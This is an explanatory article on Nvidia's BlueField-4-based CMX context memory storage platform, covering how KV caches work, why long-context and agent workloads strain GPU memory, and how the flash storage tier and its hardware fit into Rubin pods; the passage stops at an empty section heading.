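# Nvidia's BlueField-4 context memory storage platform for long-context and agentic AI

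## What did Nvidia announce, and what is context memory?

CMX is a storage platform from the American chip company Nvidia that keeps the working memory of large language models on flash drives and lets many racks of processors share that memory. Nvidia announced it on 5 January 2026 at CES, the electronics trade show in Las Vegas, as the Inference Context Memory Storage Platform (ICMS), and renamed it CMX in March. It is intended for cloud providers, AI laboratories and other companies that run language models for many users, especially users who work with very long documents or with AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps). In the launch press release, Nvidia (2026) claimed that the platform delivers up to five times as many tokens (pieces of text about the size of a word) per second as "traditional storage", with up to five times the power efficiency.

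"Context memory" is Nvidia's name for what engineers call the KV cache, the keys and values that a model has computed for earlier text and stores to avoid recomputing them. The cache normally sits in the memory of the GPU, the chip that runs the model. This memory is fast, but expensive and scarce. A chatbot needs the cache for the few seconds it takes to answer, so CMX is useful only if there are good reasons to keep it much longer.

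### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model answers a question in two stages, which *What are KV caches really?* (Lockwood, 2026) describes from the user's point of view. The first stage, prefill, is a pause during which the model runs the whole input through its layers. The input includes the question, any attached documents and the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. The length of the pause is called the time to first token, and it increases with the length of the input. In the second stage, decode, the answer appears piece by piece. The model repeatedly predicts one token, appends it to the text, and uses the lengthened text to predict the next.

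Keys and values belong to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In the standard design, every layer turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position t, the model compares its query q with the key k of every token up to that point, and uses the results as weights for mixing the values v:

output(t) = Σ w(t,i) · v(i), summed over all i ≤ t, with w(t,i) proportional to exp( q(t) · k(i) / √d )

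Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the weights add up to one. An earlier token's key determines its weight, and its value is what it contributes to the sum. The sum stops at t, so later text doesn't affect it, and the keys and values of old tokens stay the same when the model appends a new one. The model also never needs an old query again, so the cache holds only keys and values.

Raschka's *Coding the KV Cache in LLMs* shows the saving on a text that begins "Time flies", where the model computes the key and value for "Time" once and reuses them twice. This hardly matters for three or four words, but it does for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 100. Without a cache, the model would process 1,000 tokens to get the first token of the answer, 1,001 to get the second, and so on up to 1,099. That adds up to 104,950 tokens, compared with 1,099 with a cache.

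Lockwood points out that everyone who runs these models already uses a KV cache during decode. Without one, the user would wait through the prefill pause again before every word. CMX adds a place to store that cache after the answer is finished, in case the same text comes up again, so a single short answer doesn't need CMX.

However, the stored cache for a document such as a contract can be reused only if the text before it is identical, token for token. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a token's keys and values depend on everything that precedes it, and changing one word at the top makes the cache for everything after it stale. In separate notes on KV caching, Lockwood lists research that tries to loosen this condition, for instance by stitching cached fragments into new prompts or by rewriting a prompt until it matches one already in the cache. He warns that the model's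 output gets worse as the rewriting gets more aggressive. Ordinary prefix reuse does not degrade the output, and it suits a common situation in which thousands of requests begin with the same system prompt and could share one stored copy.

### An agent that waits

A server has a much stronger reason to keep old caches for an agent than for a chatbot conversation. *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* (Diogo, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model processes its context and emits a tool call, the tool returns some tokens, and all of this goes back into the model.

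Suppose a law firm has an agent check a 100,000-token contract file against recent court rulings (the figures here are invented for illustration). The model first runs prefill over the whole file, then decodes a 200-token request to a search tool. The agent then waits ten minutes, because a lawyer has to approve the search and it runs on another machine. During that time the GPU does no work on this task, but the keys and values of 100,200 tokens still occupy memory that other users' requests could use. The model can continue once the tool returns 2,000 tokens of results.

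Prefill covers only the 2,000 new tokens if the cache is still available, but 102,200 tokens, or 51 times as many, if the server has evicted it to make room. Keeping the cache cuts computation by a large factor, though somewhat less than 51, because each new token must still attend to all the old ones.

After eviction, the server can rebuild the cache from the text it still has, so the agent forgets nothing. Nvidia described such data as "derived and recomputable" in the technical post that accompanied the launch. Rebuilding the cache takes GPU time and makes the user wait. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, likewise says that when GPU memory runs short, the system discards the cache and reruns prefill, which increases both delay and cost. *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5* (Singh, 2026) reports a Red Hat test in which moving KV cache out of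 GPU memory for later reuse cut the time to first token from 60 seconds to 10.

An agent can also have to repeat this work at every step. Diogo estimates that with a context of N tokens and T tool calls, the model takes in roughly N × T tokens of input over a session. Twenty searches by the law firm's agent would come to more than two million tokens, nearly all of which the model has processed before. Reading most of them from an intact cache takes little compute, but if the cache is evicted during every wait, the model has to process them all from scratch.

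Ten minutes fits poorly with the cache durations that AI companies offer. According to Lockwood's notes, OpenAI keeps cached prompts in GPU memory for five to ten minutes, or an hour at most, and has an extended option that keeps them on flash drives inside the server for up to 24 hours. Anthropic offers five minutes or one hour, and charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write to the shorter cache and twice the normal price to write to the longer one. Companies already find it worthwhile to keep caches after an answer ends, and at least one already uses flash to do so, so CMX extends existing practice. But a drive inside one server is most useful to that server, and a busy operator may want to resume the agent on a different one.

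Nvidia designed CMX to address that difficulty. Elmeleegy (2026), in *More Performance From Every Byte*, explains that Dynamo, Nvidia's software for running models across many GPUs, moves context to CMX while it is not in use and returns it before the model needs it again. In the example, the cache would leave the GPU while the lawyer deliberated and return shortly before the search results arrived, possibly to another server. Elmeleegy, who writes for Nvidia, adds that paused context can also be kept nearby in the memory attached to the server's CPU, so a two-second tool call may never involve CMX. CMX matters more when waits are longer, or when so many agents are paused that the nearer tiers are full.

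Nvidia's January post presents the new tier as "long-term memory" for agents, but "long-term" seems to mean longer than a cache would survive on the GPU. The same post calls the data in the tier ephemeral, and leaves query histories, logs and the state of inactive conversations to ordinary shared storage. The tier holds the KV cache, the bulky numerical data that a particular model produces as it processes text, whereas an agent's memory in the everyday sense is the text of its notes, its conclusions and the record of what it has done.

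### The machines involved

The GPU memory here is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast but scarce and sits beside the processor. The model's parameters and the KV cache have to share this limited space. Elmeleegy argues against simply adding more HBM to each GPU. He compares HBM to a warehouse in which capacity is floor space and bandwidth is the number of loading docks. Once the docks are saturated, a bigger warehouse does not get goods out any faster.

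The comparison fits caches in active use, because the GPU has to read them again for every token it produces. A paused agent's cache uses no bandwidth. It only takes up capacity, which more HBM would provide. The better reason to move it elsewhere is price, and Elmeleegy opens his post with tightening memory supply and rising prices.

Flash drives, or SSDs, hold far more data per dollar than HBM but are much slower to read. Data centres already have plenty of them, both inside individual servers and in the large shared systems that store company records. Elmeleegy distinguishes CMX from both: several servers can share it, unlike a drive inside one machine, and it omits the long-term data protection that adds overhead to enterprise storage. Nvidia can leave out that protection because a drive failure doesn't destroy any documents, and the model can recompute the lost data by running prefill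 again.

Nvidia manages the drives with a data processing unit (DPU), a processor that takes over networking, storage and security work from a server's main CPU. It presented this DPU, BlueField-4, before the storage platform, at its GTC conference in Washington in October 2025, as a general-purpose part for storage, networking and security. According to a June 2026 Nvidia product overview, BlueField-4 controls the flash drives in CMX's storage machines, while in the GPU servers it sends requests for stored context and enforces who may access it.

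Those GPU servers belong to Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in the main Rubin rack. Several such racks, with their network and storage, make up a pod. CMX shares context within a pod over Ethernet. Nvidia labels the tier G3.5 because it falls between a server's own drives (G3) and general shared storage (G4).

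### From ICMS to CMX

Much of what Nvidia announced at CES in January was a new use for technology it had already introduced. Dynamo dated from March 2025 and BlueField-4 from that October. In the press release, Nvidia combined them with a shared pool of flash storage, named the result ICMS, and promised BlueField-4 for the second half of 2026.

Nvidia used the original name for about ten weeks. On 16 March 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, Nvidia (2026) announced STX, a "modular reference architecture" for storage that other companies can use to build their own products. The press release introduced the name CMX and described the platform as part of the first rack-scale implementation of STX. Nvidia also reissued its January technical post. Nvidia's *Storage Networking & Security*, an index of its developer blog, now lists the post with CMX in its title and the date 16 March, though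 the post's web address still contains the old name. A reader who finds the post today could reasonably conclude that the platform first appeared in March. TrendForce writes that Nvidia introduced CMX in January, which is true of the platform but not of the name.

Later announcements mostly added detail. On 31 May, at GTC Taipei, Nvidia (2026) described security functions for what it now called Vera BlueField-4 STX, and still expected partners to have STX systems available in the second half of the year. The CMX overview followed in June. On 5 November Nvidia published two posts about memory, Elmeleegy's and a longer technical companion. In the companion, Nvidia (2026) treats CMX, the storage tier that had been the whole announcement in January, as one of five ways to get more work out of each byte. The others include a more compact number format and a CPU with more memory of its own.

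ICMS is the old name of CMX. STX is broader. Nvidia's product page describes it as a foundation for storage across training, analytics and inference (running a finished model for users), whereas CMX holds only KV cache. A storage company could therefore build an STX system for training data that had no connection with context memory. The flash maker Solidigm's *Understanding CMX (Context Memory eXtension) in Data Storage for AI* expands the name, but Nvidia's press release, overview and product page use only the phrase "CMX context memory storage".

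### Where the two descriptions part

It is unclear whether Nvidia changed only the platform's name or also the platform itself. In his notes on the platform, Lockwood records inconsistencies between what Nvidia launched as ICMS and what it launched as CMX and STX, and says he finds them "very confusing". He works for VAST Data, a storage company that is one of Nvidia's partners on CMX, but writes that he has no inside knowledge and relies on public sources.

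In its January technical post, Nvidia gave BlueField-4 a 64-core Grace CPU, but in March it described a "new, storage-optimized" BlueField-4 with a Vera CPU, a later design. The specification seems to have changed at least for storage, since in January the Grace version was to power the storage platform too. There may also be two versions of the chip, one for GPU servers and one for storage machines. The June overview can be read that way, since it mentions Vera cores only in connection with the storage processor.

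The design of the storage enclosure is even less settled. At CES, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described enclosures that each have four BlueField processors and, by his figures, 600 terabytes of flash. Lockwood found that this matched a 32-drive product that the server maker AIC announced at the same time. But that product does not appear to be an STX design, and the STX enclosures that the manufacturers Quanta and Supermicro later showed hold 24 drives.

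Nvidia's efficiency figure also changed between announcements. In January it was fivefold, compared with traditional storage. The March press release gave a fourfold figure for STX, compared with "traditional CPU architectures", and the June overview gave a fivefold figure for CMX. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different products and baselines, but they are easy to quote as if they were the same claim.

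Lockwood calls CMX an architectural blueprint. That fits Nvidia's later material better than the company's January description, "a fully integrated storage infrastructure", which sounds like a finished product. In the later material, Nvidia supplies the processor, the network and much of the software, while its partners build the boxes. Lockwood could not establish whether a partner may depart from the enclosure Huang described and still use the CMX name. If so, two systems sold as CMX could differ in their drives and software, and a speed measured on one would be weak evidence about the other.

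## Why do long contexts and agents run out of GPU memory?

The KV cache of a single long conversation can take up as much GPU memory as a fair-sized model. Its size per token depends only on the model's design. For ordinary attention, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *HBF Sucks?*, a study of flash memory mounted beside the GPU, use a formula that comes to:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

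The factor of 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so there are fewer KV heads than heads. The head dimension is the number of entries in each key. Each entry takes two bytes in the common 16-bit format.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for each token take 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. A context of 131,072 tokens, the most Llama 3.1 accepts, needs 43 GB. A model of the same shape that accepted a million tokens would need 328 GB.

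A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, so the million-token cache would not fit even if the GPU held nothing else. The GPU also has to hold the model, whose 70 billion parameters take 140 GB at two bytes each. The remaining 148 GB can hold three caches of 131,072 tokens and a little working data.

Operators can overcome this limit for any one user by spreading a model and its caches over many GPUs. But the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack have 20.7 TB of HBM in total, which could hold fewer than 500 caches of 43 GB, and a large AI service has far more users than that.

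Smaller models do not necessarily have much smaller caches. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, but its cache is four fifths the size. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, which gives 262 KB per token and 34 GB for 131,072 tokens. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives about 32 GB for a request of that length, which is the same amount in binary gigabytes. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference with KV Offloading* (2026) lists 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and only 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which stores its keys and values in compressed form.

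The same paper gives an example of how a memory shortage slows a GPU. A B200, a GPU from the generation before Rubin, runs Llama 3.1 405B with 60 GB free for caches. Each user asks a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document whose keys and values already exist. Each cache takes more than 33 GB, so fewer than two requests fit at once. The GPU then has fewer than 60 new tokens to process at a time, although it needs about 4,000 to keep its processors busy.

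### Computation grows faster than memory

Every token adds the same amount to the cache, so twice the text needs twice the memory. The attention part of prefill grows faster. The token at position t compares its query with t keys, so a prompt of N tokens requires this many comparisons in each head:

1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1) / 2

This is about half of N squared, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

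Prefill also includes work that grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. Each token passes through the model's weights, which takes about two operations per parameter regardless of the token's position. In the 80-layer model, which has 64 query heads, this work roughly equals the attention work when the prompt is about 107,000 tokens long. For longer prompts, attention takes more computation. A million-token prompt is 7.6 times as long as a 131,072-token prompt and needs 7.6 times as much cache, but about 35 times as much computation.

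A stored cache removes most of this work. In the lecture *KV Cache*, Jiang (2026) explains that the computation needed for attention grows with M² if the model processes all M input tokens from scratch, but with M × s if it processes only s new tokens and reads the rest from a cache. Jiang has a stake in the subject as a developer of LMCache, an open-source program for storing KV caches, but the result follows directly from how attention works.

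A stored byte saves more computation in a long context than in a short one. Later tokens take more computation to process because they have more predecessors, but they take up no more storage. The time needed to read a cache back grows only in proportion to context length, so storing the cache becomes more attractive relative to recomputing it as contexts grow.

### What agents add

Long documents put some pressure on memory, but agents add much more because they resend their whole history to the model after every tool call. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded their own daily work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The data cover 43 developers, 4,265 sessions and about 357,000 model calls. In a typical call, the server read about 119,000 tokens from its cache, processed 875 new ones and generated 214.

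In the 80-layer model, a session of that size would occupy 39 GB. Without the cache, one call would need nearly 70 times as many attention comparisons and 137 times as much other prefill work. Agent operators therefore can't easily do without the cache, however much memory it takes.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They analysed 11.7 million requests made over two weeks on an agent platform at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, which runs more than 10,000 GPUs. The median request had 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens, and one in ten had more than 229,000 input tokens.

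*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, uses agent runs from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. In the set with the longest contexts, which stopped at 64,000 tokens, a run had 157 turns on average, with a mean context of 32,721 tokens and 429 tokens added per turn. The added tokens were 1.3% of the context, so the model could reuse the other 98.7%. Papers report high cache hit rates for agents largely because each call adds a little text to a long history.

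The reusable share of input is lower in ordinary traffic. Wang and colleagues found that more than 80% of the input was reusable in two Alibaba clusters serving coding agents, compared with 54–62% in earlier measurements of chat. Li and colleagues replayed four two-hour traces from the same Alibaba service, covering chat, API requests, code and long reasoning. Their simulated cache supplied only 38–53% of the input.

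| Source | Workload | Typical input per call | Share of input reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | about 120,000 tokens | 95.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | General agents at Ant Group | 70,026 tokens | 98.1% in the median request |
| Wu and colleagues | Agents in training at DeepSeek | 32,721 tokens | 98.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Coding agents at Alibaba | – | over 80% |
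| Li and colleagues | Mixed traffic at Alibaba | about 600 to 4,500 tokens | 38–53% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. Zhu and Zheng and their colleagues reported actual reuse, while Wang and colleagues assumed an unlimited cache and Wu and colleagues calculated how much reuse the text would allow. Still, the gap between agents and other traffic is too large to be explained by these different methods alone.

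Agents do not always have high hit rates, though. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 traces, including one from Open Deep Research, a program in which a supervising agent assigns work to several researcher agents. The program called the model 39.5 times per task on average but could reuse only 20% of its input, because the calls belonged to many short, separate histories. The value of a cache therefore depends on whether each call continues the same text, and the number of calls is a poor guide to it.

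Agent sessions also share text. Wang and colleagues traced 18–20% of all reuse to system prompts, which are the same for every user of a given agent program, and about two thirds to earlier turns of the same session. Sessions can share one copy of a system prompt, but each needs its own history, so most of the memory pressure comes from the number of sessions open at once.

*Capture the lifecycle* (2026) reports that two coding agents at a large cloud provider together had more than 27,000 active sessions at their peak. The paper puts the reusable context in its traces at 3 to 134 GB on GLM-4.7, an open-weight model. Even at 3 GB each, 27,000 sessions would need 81 TB, about as much HBM as four Rubin racks contain.

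### Most of the memory is waiting

A cache that the model will soon reuse can stay on or near the GPU, so a high hit rate alone does not justify a new storage tier. In the Alibaba clusters, about 90% of reuse happened within roughly 100 seconds of the previous use. Zhu and colleagues found that the median tool call took 0.3 seconds and that 90% finished within 13.6 seconds.

People are slower to respond: in the same data, the median wait for a human was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes. At Ant Group, about 7% of the waits for a user's answer exceeded five minutes, compared with 0.7% of the waits for a computer command. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of one day of traffic from three agent services, also reports sessions that sat idle for minutes to hours and then resumed.

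These long waits are a small share of all waits, but they account for a large share of memory use. Zheng and colleagues measure memory use in token-seconds, the number of tokens in a context multiplied by the time it stays open. The law firm's agent held 100,200 tokens for ten minutes while a lawyer considered its request, or about 60 million token-seconds. Writing the 200-token request took four seconds at 50 tokens a second, or 0.4 million token-seconds, so nearly all of the agent's memory use came while it waited for the lawyer.

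At Ant Group, 14.3% of sessions accounted for 98.5% of the token-seconds. Chen and colleagues estimated that when 100 sessions are open at once, paused sessions hold 27% to 96% of the cache, excluding text that several sessions share, depending on the workload. Moving paused caches to a separate store would free some of the GPU memory this cache occupies at the low end of that range, and almost all of it at the high end.

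Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026), in *CacheWise*, describe what happens when a server has too little room. If open sessions have caches of sizes d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and the GPU has memory M for them, the server can keep everything as long as

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + … ≤ M

The sum on the left side keeps growing because every turn adds text, and the median session in the paper's Claude Code data lasted 36 minutes. Once the sum exceeds M, the server has to evict a cache. Many servers evict the one that has gone unused the longest, which may belong to an agent whose tool is about to finish. The server must then run prefill again for that agent's next call, and the rebuilt cache pushes out another one. A busy server can spend much of its time rebuilding caches it had evicted.

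Zhu and colleagues also calculated what it would take to keep caches longer. They assumed that a server evicts a paused cache after a fixed time and that the model must then reprocess the whole history.

| Time before eviction | Input found in cache | Paused cache relative to active cache | Tokens processed per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 | 18.9 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | about 1.9 | 7.4 |
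| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 | 1.8 |

Keeping caches for an hour instead of five minutes takes 2.7 times the storage but eliminates three quarters of the prefill work. As the last column shows, the model processes 1.8 tokens for every new one instead of 7.4. The hit rate rises by fewer than five points, but when it is already above 90%, the share of misses is a better measure of the savings.

If a server keeps caches for an hour, about five sixths of the stored data belongs to sessions that the GPU is not serving. This is probably the best quantitative case for a tier like CMX, but the figures come from researchers' own coding sessions and a simplified rule, so another service could get quite different ones. In the same data, actual cache hit rates began to drop after about five minutes of idleness and were close to zero after an hour. About 81% of the tokens that the two companies' servers processed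 as new were old text whose cache was gone.

Ant Group's servers also lost caches. Zheng and colleagues looked at requests that began a new task after a long idle period or a change of context. The servers reused 41% of the input tokens in these requests, although 87% were reusable in principle. But these requests made up only 2.6% of the total. More storage would not recover all of the difference either, because a request can also miss its cache when the scheduler sends it to the wrong machine.

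Keeping more data can waste memory, because a server usually can't distinguish a paused session from a finished one. In one of Alibaba's chat traces, Chen and colleagues found that evicting data after five minutes would lose 27% of the possible reuse within sessions, yet 51% of the token-seconds in the cache would still belong to sessions that had already ended. A longer limit would keep more data for paused sessions, but also more for finished ones.

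Some caches also become useless before the session ends. When a history approaches the model's context limit, coding agents replace it with a summary, so the keys and values cached for the old text no longer match anything in the next request. Zhu and colleagues saw this at least once in 9.7% of sessions.

In the traces that Li and colleagues replayed, only 6% to 47% of cache blocks (short runs of tokens stored together) ever served a second request, and the most popular tenth of the blocks supplied at least 64% of all reuse. A good cache keeps those popular blocks close to the GPU, so a flash tier further away mostly receives the rest. In the simulation, the flash tier wrote more data than it read on every trace. The traffic was not mainly from agents, and an agent-heavy service should do better. Still, an operator cannot assume that cache hits will grow in proportion to the tier's capacity.

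### Why not add more HBM?

Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has little or no more memory than the preceding GB300, although adding memory would be the obvious remedy. In its technical post of 5 November, Nvidia gives a capacity of 288 GB per GPU for both, while bandwidth roughly doubled to 19.2 TB/s. Elmeleegy puts the rise in capacity at roughly 3%. Wu and colleagues find that memory capacity and network speed have both fallen behind computing power over a longer period. They calculate that between Nvidia's Ampere and Blackwell generations, the amount of data a GPU could move in and out for each unit of computation fell by a factor of 14.4.

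Part of the reason is that memory is in short supply. Elmeleegy expects the shortage and the rise in prices to continue in the near term, so an operator that bought more GPUs to get more memory would pay a premium for their HBM. It would also be paying for processors that paused agents don't use.

Nvidia's main argument is about bandwidth, which Elmeleegy compares to a warehouse's loading docks. During decode, a GPU has to read the model's weights and the caches of all active users for each token it adds to their answers. Nvidia's figures are 288 GB of memory and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth, so reading the full memory takes 15 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens a second. If Nvidia doubled the memory without raising the bandwidth, and operators filled the new space with active caches, the limit would fall to about 33.

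Nvidia quotes results for Rubin at 160 tokens per second per user on AgentX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At that speed, a GPU has time to read only 120 GB per token, less than half of its memory. This limit applies to the simplest form of decoding, and a model can get around it by guessing several tokens ahead or reading only part of the cache. Still, the calculation supports Nvidia's claim that a fast service could not use much more HBM for active users.

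Paused caches use no bandwidth, and the same GPU would have more than 160 GB free to hold them. The main reason to move them elsewhere is the price of HBM.

CPU memory is a closer alternative to flash than HBM is. According to Nvidia's technical post, each Vera CPU can have up to 1.5 TB, so the 36 CPUs in a Rubin rack could have as much as 54 TB, or 2.6 times the rack's HBM. By the ratios in Zhu and colleagues' calculation, if active caches filled the HBM, this would be enough to keep paused caches for five minutes but not for an hour. In practice, model weights take up part of the HBM, which leaves room for fewer active caches, so the CPU memory could keep paused caches for longer. However, the CPUs also need some of that memory for other work. A service with mostly short pauses might therefore benefit little from a flash tier.

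Elmeleegy also points out that some agent runs process up to 3 million tokens. Like Diogo's estimate, this seems to be a running total over many calls, so it is a poor guide to how much memory a run needs. An agent could reach 3 million tokens in 25 calls with a cache that never holds more than 120,000 tokens.

The argument serves Nvidia's interests. The company buys HBM from other manufacturers and sells the processors, network equipment and software that make up most of the alternative, and Elmeleegy's post promotes CMX by name and lists its partners. The argument also gives customers a reason to accept that the new GPU has about as much memory as the old one. Elmeleegy cites up to 30 times more agent throughput per dollar on AgentX from nearly the same HBM capacity, but the systems compared also differ in GPU, CPU, network and software. The result shows that operators can get much more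 out of the same capacity, but not how much a flash tier contributes.

Wu and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, agree with part of Nvidia's case. They write that GPU and CPU memory can hold only a small proportion of the caches that long agent runs produce, and that larger, cheaper flash storage is necessary. DeepSeek met this need without CMX by keeping its caches on 3FS, a storage system it built itself.

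## What is the new storage tier made of, and where does it sit?

DeepSeek keeps its caches on a file system that also supplies data to its training jobs. Nvidia proposes dedicated flash enclosures for KV cache, with their own processors and network ports, in the same group of racks as the GPUs. Nvidia ranks memory and storage by distance from the GPU to explain where these enclosures belong.

### Four levels and a gap

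Nvidia set out the ranking in its January technical post, with a typical access time for each level.

| Level | Where the cache sits | Access time | Nvidia's intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | HBM on the GPU | nanoseconds | caches that the model is reading to produce output |
| G2 | memory attached to the server's CPU | 10–100 nanoseconds | overflow from HBM, and caches on their way back to it |
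| G3 | drives in the server or its rack | microseconds | caches that the model will probably need again soon |
| G4 | shared file or object storage | milliseconds | old or rarely used caches, histories, logs and results |

These times are order-of-magnitude figures. The largest increase is the last, from microseconds to milliseconds, and Nvidia places CMX between these two levels, as G3.5. The post gives no access time for G3.5, but describes it as large enough to hold the context of many agents and close enough to the GPUs that software can copy context back without stalling decode.

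Access time matters less for a KV cache than the table suggests, because it measures only the wait for the first byte, and a cache has billions of bytes. Over a 25 GB/s link, about what CMX offers a single GPU, the 80-layer model's 43 GB cache for 131,072 tokens takes 1.7 seconds to arrive, so an extra millisecond at the start is negligible. The delays add up if software fetches the cache in small pieces, one after another. At 16 tokens per block, a common size, this cache has 8,192 blocks, and waiting one millisecond for each would add 8.2 seconds. Requesting many blocks at once avoids most of that delay. Nvidia's stronger objections to G4 are therefore its limited bandwidth and the extra work it does on each byte.

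### What is wrong with the drives already there

Drives inside a GPU server (G3) are fast, but they mainly serve the four GPUs in that server, which is awkward when an agent resumes on another server. They also fill up unevenly, so one server may evict caches while another has free space. *NVIDIA STX & CMX* (2026), an account of the platform by the analyst firm NAND Research, also lists management complexity and limited scaling as drawbacks of local drives.

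Nvidia also argues that a shared tier avoids storing the same context on many servers, but this benefit seems smaller. For example, an agent program's 20,000-token system prompt would take 6.6 GB in the 80-layer model. Storing a separate copy on each of the 288 GPU servers in a Rubin pod would take 1.9 TB, a tiny part of the thousands of terabytes that Nvidia plans for a pod.

Servers can also share their local drives. Lockwood describes software from the storage company WEKA that runs inside GPU servers and combines their drives into one pool. But the pool grows only when the operator adds servers or installs larger drives, and the software uses processor time on machines bought for their GPUs. Separate enclosures let the operator add flash without adding GPUs.

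Every server can already read shared storage (G4), and it can be very large, but keeping its data safe takes extra work. Nvidia lists replication, metadata management and background consistency checks, all running on standard x86 server processors. If a system keeps three copies of everything, storing a 43 GB cache means writing 129 GB to drives. That is wasteful for data that a GPU can recompute, so CMX omits such protection.

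This argument works best against an enterprise storage system with all its protections switched on. An operator could avoid much of the same overhead by running ordinary flash servers without replication. Nvidia attributes part of its claimed fivefold gain in power efficiency to avoiding this overhead, but doesn't say how much.

### Earlier caches on flash and disk

AI companies were storing KV cache outside GPU memory well before CMX. DeepSeek introduced disk-based context caching for its API in August 2024 and charged less for input already in the cache. That year, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Kimi, described Mooncake, a serving system that pools the CPU memory and drives of many GPU servers into one shared KV cache.

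The hardware at both ends of CMX also existed in some form before Nvidia announced it. In 2025 Supermicro introduced a flash enclosure run by BlueField-3, the previous generation of Nvidia's DPU. Supermicro (2026) says in the press release for its CMX server that this enclosure proved the idea feasible. Supermicro's specifications for a BlueField-3 model list 24 drive bays and two 200 Gb/s network ports. According to Lockwood, his employer, VAST Data, had also used DPUs in its drive enclosures and adapted its storage software to run on BlueField processors inside GPU servers.

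In the SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) call CMX "just another re-brand" of storage servers attached to GPU servers, with BlueField cards in place of Nvidia's simpler ConnectX network cards. This is mostly fair as a description of the hardware, though the substitution matters somewhat. A BlueField has its own CPU cores and memory, so it can run storage software without a separate host processor.

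CMX is new mainly in how Nvidia combines the parts. Nvidia, which also makes the GPUs, specifies where CMX sits in the pod and how much flash each GPU gets, and the CMX software handles KV cache as a separate kind of data. A cloud provider could have assembled something similar in 2025, but it would have had to choose the proportions and write much of the software itself.

### A BlueField at each end

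BlueField-4 processors in the GPU servers request stored context, and others in the flash enclosures serve it. A Rubin rack has 18 servers, called compute trays. Each has one BlueField-4, according to Nvidia's March post on the Vera Rubin pod. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists the processor with 800 Gb/s networking, 64 Grace CPU cores, up to 128 GB of memory and a small drive of its own. The speed and core count are unchanged since the January launch. Tom's Hardware reports that BlueField-4 has twice the bandwidth and six times the computing power of BlueField-3.

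In its June datasheet, Nvidia treats the Grace and Vera versions of BlueField-4 as separate products, so the Vera version announced in March did not replace the Grace one. The BlueField-4 DPU has Grace cores and does general infrastructure work, while the BlueField-4 STX storage processor has a Vera CPU and ConnectX-9 networking. Patel and colleagues write that the storage processor has two ConnectX-9 network cards, compared with one in the version for GPU servers.

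Its number of CPU cores is less certain. In a later post on storage benchmarks, Nvidia says the Vera CPU has 88 cores. In his separate notes on STX, Lockwood says the BlueField-4s in storage servers have 64 cores and 128 GB of memory, the same as the Grace version. He also calls them "low-bin", a term for chips that fall short of the full specification. He may be describing a Vera chip with some cores switched off, or he may have taken the figures from the older design.

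It is also unclear how much CMX would gain from faster cores. In Nvidia's benchmarks, Vera was up to 1.43 times as fast as an x86 processor at encryption, 3.67 times as fast at computing checksums, and 3.26 times as fast at reconstructing lost data. Nvidia ran these tests on data already in memory, without drives or a network. CMX does not reconstruct lost data, and BlueField-4 has dedicated circuits for encryption and checksums. The extra speed is probably more useful for other systems that companies can build on STX, such as file storage that has to survive a drive failure.

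### Two kinds of flash enclosure

The two enclosure designs differ in processors as well as drives. AIC (2026) sells its 32-drive F2032-G6 as a JBOF ("just a bunch of flash") with either two or four BlueField-4s. The 24-drive STX server has two BlueField-4s, both the storage version. According to Patel and colleagues, a rack holds 16 STX servers, with 32 Vera CPUs and 64 ConnectX-9 cards in total.

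ServeTheHome's *AIC Gets Flashy with 32 SSD Bay JBOF Server*, a report from the Computex 2026 trade show, describes the AIC enclosure's Grace-based DPUs, which handle all access to the drives. The DPUs sit in two units, each with its own power supply, so the drives stay reachable if one unit fails. AIC also offers the enclosure for object storage and file systems.

That redundancy is useful even though a GPU can recompute the data. An enclosure with 600 TB of flash could hold the keys and values of 1.8 billion tokens for the 80-layer model. If it failed, every agent with a cache in it would have to repeat prefill, and many might do so at about the same time. A second path to the drives is an inexpensive way to avoid this and doesn't require a second copy of the data.

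### Which network?

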